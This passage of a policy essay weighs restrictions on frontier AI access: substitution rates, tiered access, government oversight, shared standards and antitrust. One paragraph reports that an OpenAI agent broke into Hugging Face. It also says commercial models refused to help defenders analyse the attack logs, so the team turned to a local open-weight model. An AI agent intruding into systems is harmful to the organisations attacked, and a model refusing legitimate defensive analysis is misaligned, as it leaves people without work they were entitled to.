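Cost is unlikely to stop them either. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Hardware can be a bigger obstacle, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3. Many people will therefore use a hosting service. Hosting services have accounts and can stop an agent, so if the tier's conditions were extended to them, the conditions would apply again to some of those who switch.

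### Whom a restriction delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something comparable. A state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital's security team probably can't. If each group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that a member has one after t years is:

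chance of a substitute = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates of obtaining a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Immediate release would therefore extend access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

Release is not necessarily better, though, because opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes, could gain almost the full benefit of the new model, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Commey chose the rates to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. In the fuller version of Commey's model, each of the four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some assumptions.

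Hugging Face's defenders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an OpenAI agent that had broken into the company. The commercial models they tried first refused, apparently because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside providers. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and preparing a vetted open-weight model as a fallback.

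Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency mode for responders they have already identified. Each use would be tied to a single case and reviewed afterwards. An agent tier could include this mode, since a defender whose systems are under attack can't wait two weeks for approval.

People disagree about how far the case supports open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, who argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its defenses within a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

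### Whether broad access is ending

Leicht, in *Cut Off*, predicts that most people will soon lose unrestricted access to the newest models. He wrote after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026, and gives three reasons:

- Security concerns lead providers to admit defenders first. The fear that rivals will train on a model's outputs adds stricter identity checks and default limits.
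- Each additional customer uses scarce computing power, unlike an additional buyer of ordinary software. Old capabilities get cheaper, but the newest ones have become more expensive.
- Once the US government oversees access for security reasons, it may use that power in trade disputes or to favour American firms.

He expects US security agencies to get a model first, followed by trusted defenders and then firms that pass demanding checks. Everyone else would use it through limited products such as chatbots. Start-ups would depend on larger companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and countries would divide into those with frontier AI and those without.

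Leicht doesn't welcome this. He recommends building more data centres, and strengthening defences against attacks so that providers have less reason to restrict models. Other countries could offer cheap energy to American companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access, and withdraw the energy if the companies broke the agreement.

RUSI's commentary focuses more on who makes these decisions. It accepts that vetting experts and releasing models in stages can be reasonable, but warns of three dangers in treating access as a matter of national security. Access becomes fragmented, because each company sets its own tiers and people who are denied access have no clear recourse. Other countries are excluded. And a government can pressure companies one at a time, because they have no common standard to cite.

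The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI illustrates the concern about accountability. Under the order, developers would voluntarily give the US government a preview of certain models before any other trusted partner, and the threshold for deciding which models qualify would be classified. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a published law.

Exclusion may also weaken the safety argument for restrictions. RUSI expects more countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An American provider that blocks a government's agents could lose its influence over how that government runs them.

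Neither piece includes a reply from the providers, but their policies and later releases partly answer the criticism. OpenAI says it wants to give customers as much control as possible over how they use its tools, but it reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone with a paid plan or API account, and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public within two weeks of announcing it. Access to frontier models has therefore stayed broader than Leicht predicted. His argument is stronger for versions with looser safeguards, such as Mythos, and the June order showed how quickly a government can end access for everyone.

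### One standard or separate rules

A standard shared by all closed providers would stop people from escaping one provider's conditions by moving to another closed provider. Suppose that 24 of the 40 projects that switched in the first example go to a rival closed model and do equally well there, while 16 go to an open-weight model and succeed half as often. The net reduction is 60 − 24 − 8, or 28 projects. If the rival adopts the same tier and those 24 give up, the reduction rises to 52. If those 24 move to the open-weight model instead, it rises to 40. The standard helps in either case, but it helps less when people move to open-weight models, which it doesn't cover. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover them either.

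A common standard would also let a small firm prepare one application and use it with several providers. RUSI considers the main advantage political, because companies that shared a published baseline could more easily resist government pressure. Standards take time to write, so RUSI suggests starting with agreed terms, minimum disclosures and published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

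A mistake in a shared standard would apply everywhere. Separate rules let customers leave a provider with bad conditions and let others compare the results. If one company requires a pause every 100 tool calls and another doesn't, the difference in accidents may show whether the pauses work. This would be harder to learn if every company already required the same pause.

Antitrust law also limits what providers can agree on. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that US courts judge the work of standards bodies under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. It warns that a pact in which every company pauses when one company's model fails a test may function like an agreement to restrict output. By the same reasoning, a shared format for incident reports should carry fairly little legal risk, but a shared cap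 on how many agents a small customer may run would be much riskier. A company doesn't break antitrust law if it restricts output because a law requires it to.

Separate rules can also harm competition. Pattison and colleagues note that American courts generally recognise no duty to aid competitors, so a company's own decision to refuse access is hard to challenge. A redesign that serves only to exclude rivals is easier to challenge, and they cite a maker of biopsy guns that changed its product so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. A provider might face a similar complaint if its agent tier imposed burdensome conditions on outside harnesses and exempted its own without a safety reason.

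Providers have commercial reasons to restrict access too much or too little. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and its hold over customers, whether or not it improves security. Other companies may release models too freely because openness attracts developers and the harm from misuse falls on other people. Providers could agree on safety conditions through an open standards body that includes small developers and outside researchers, while each company sets its own prices and usage limits.
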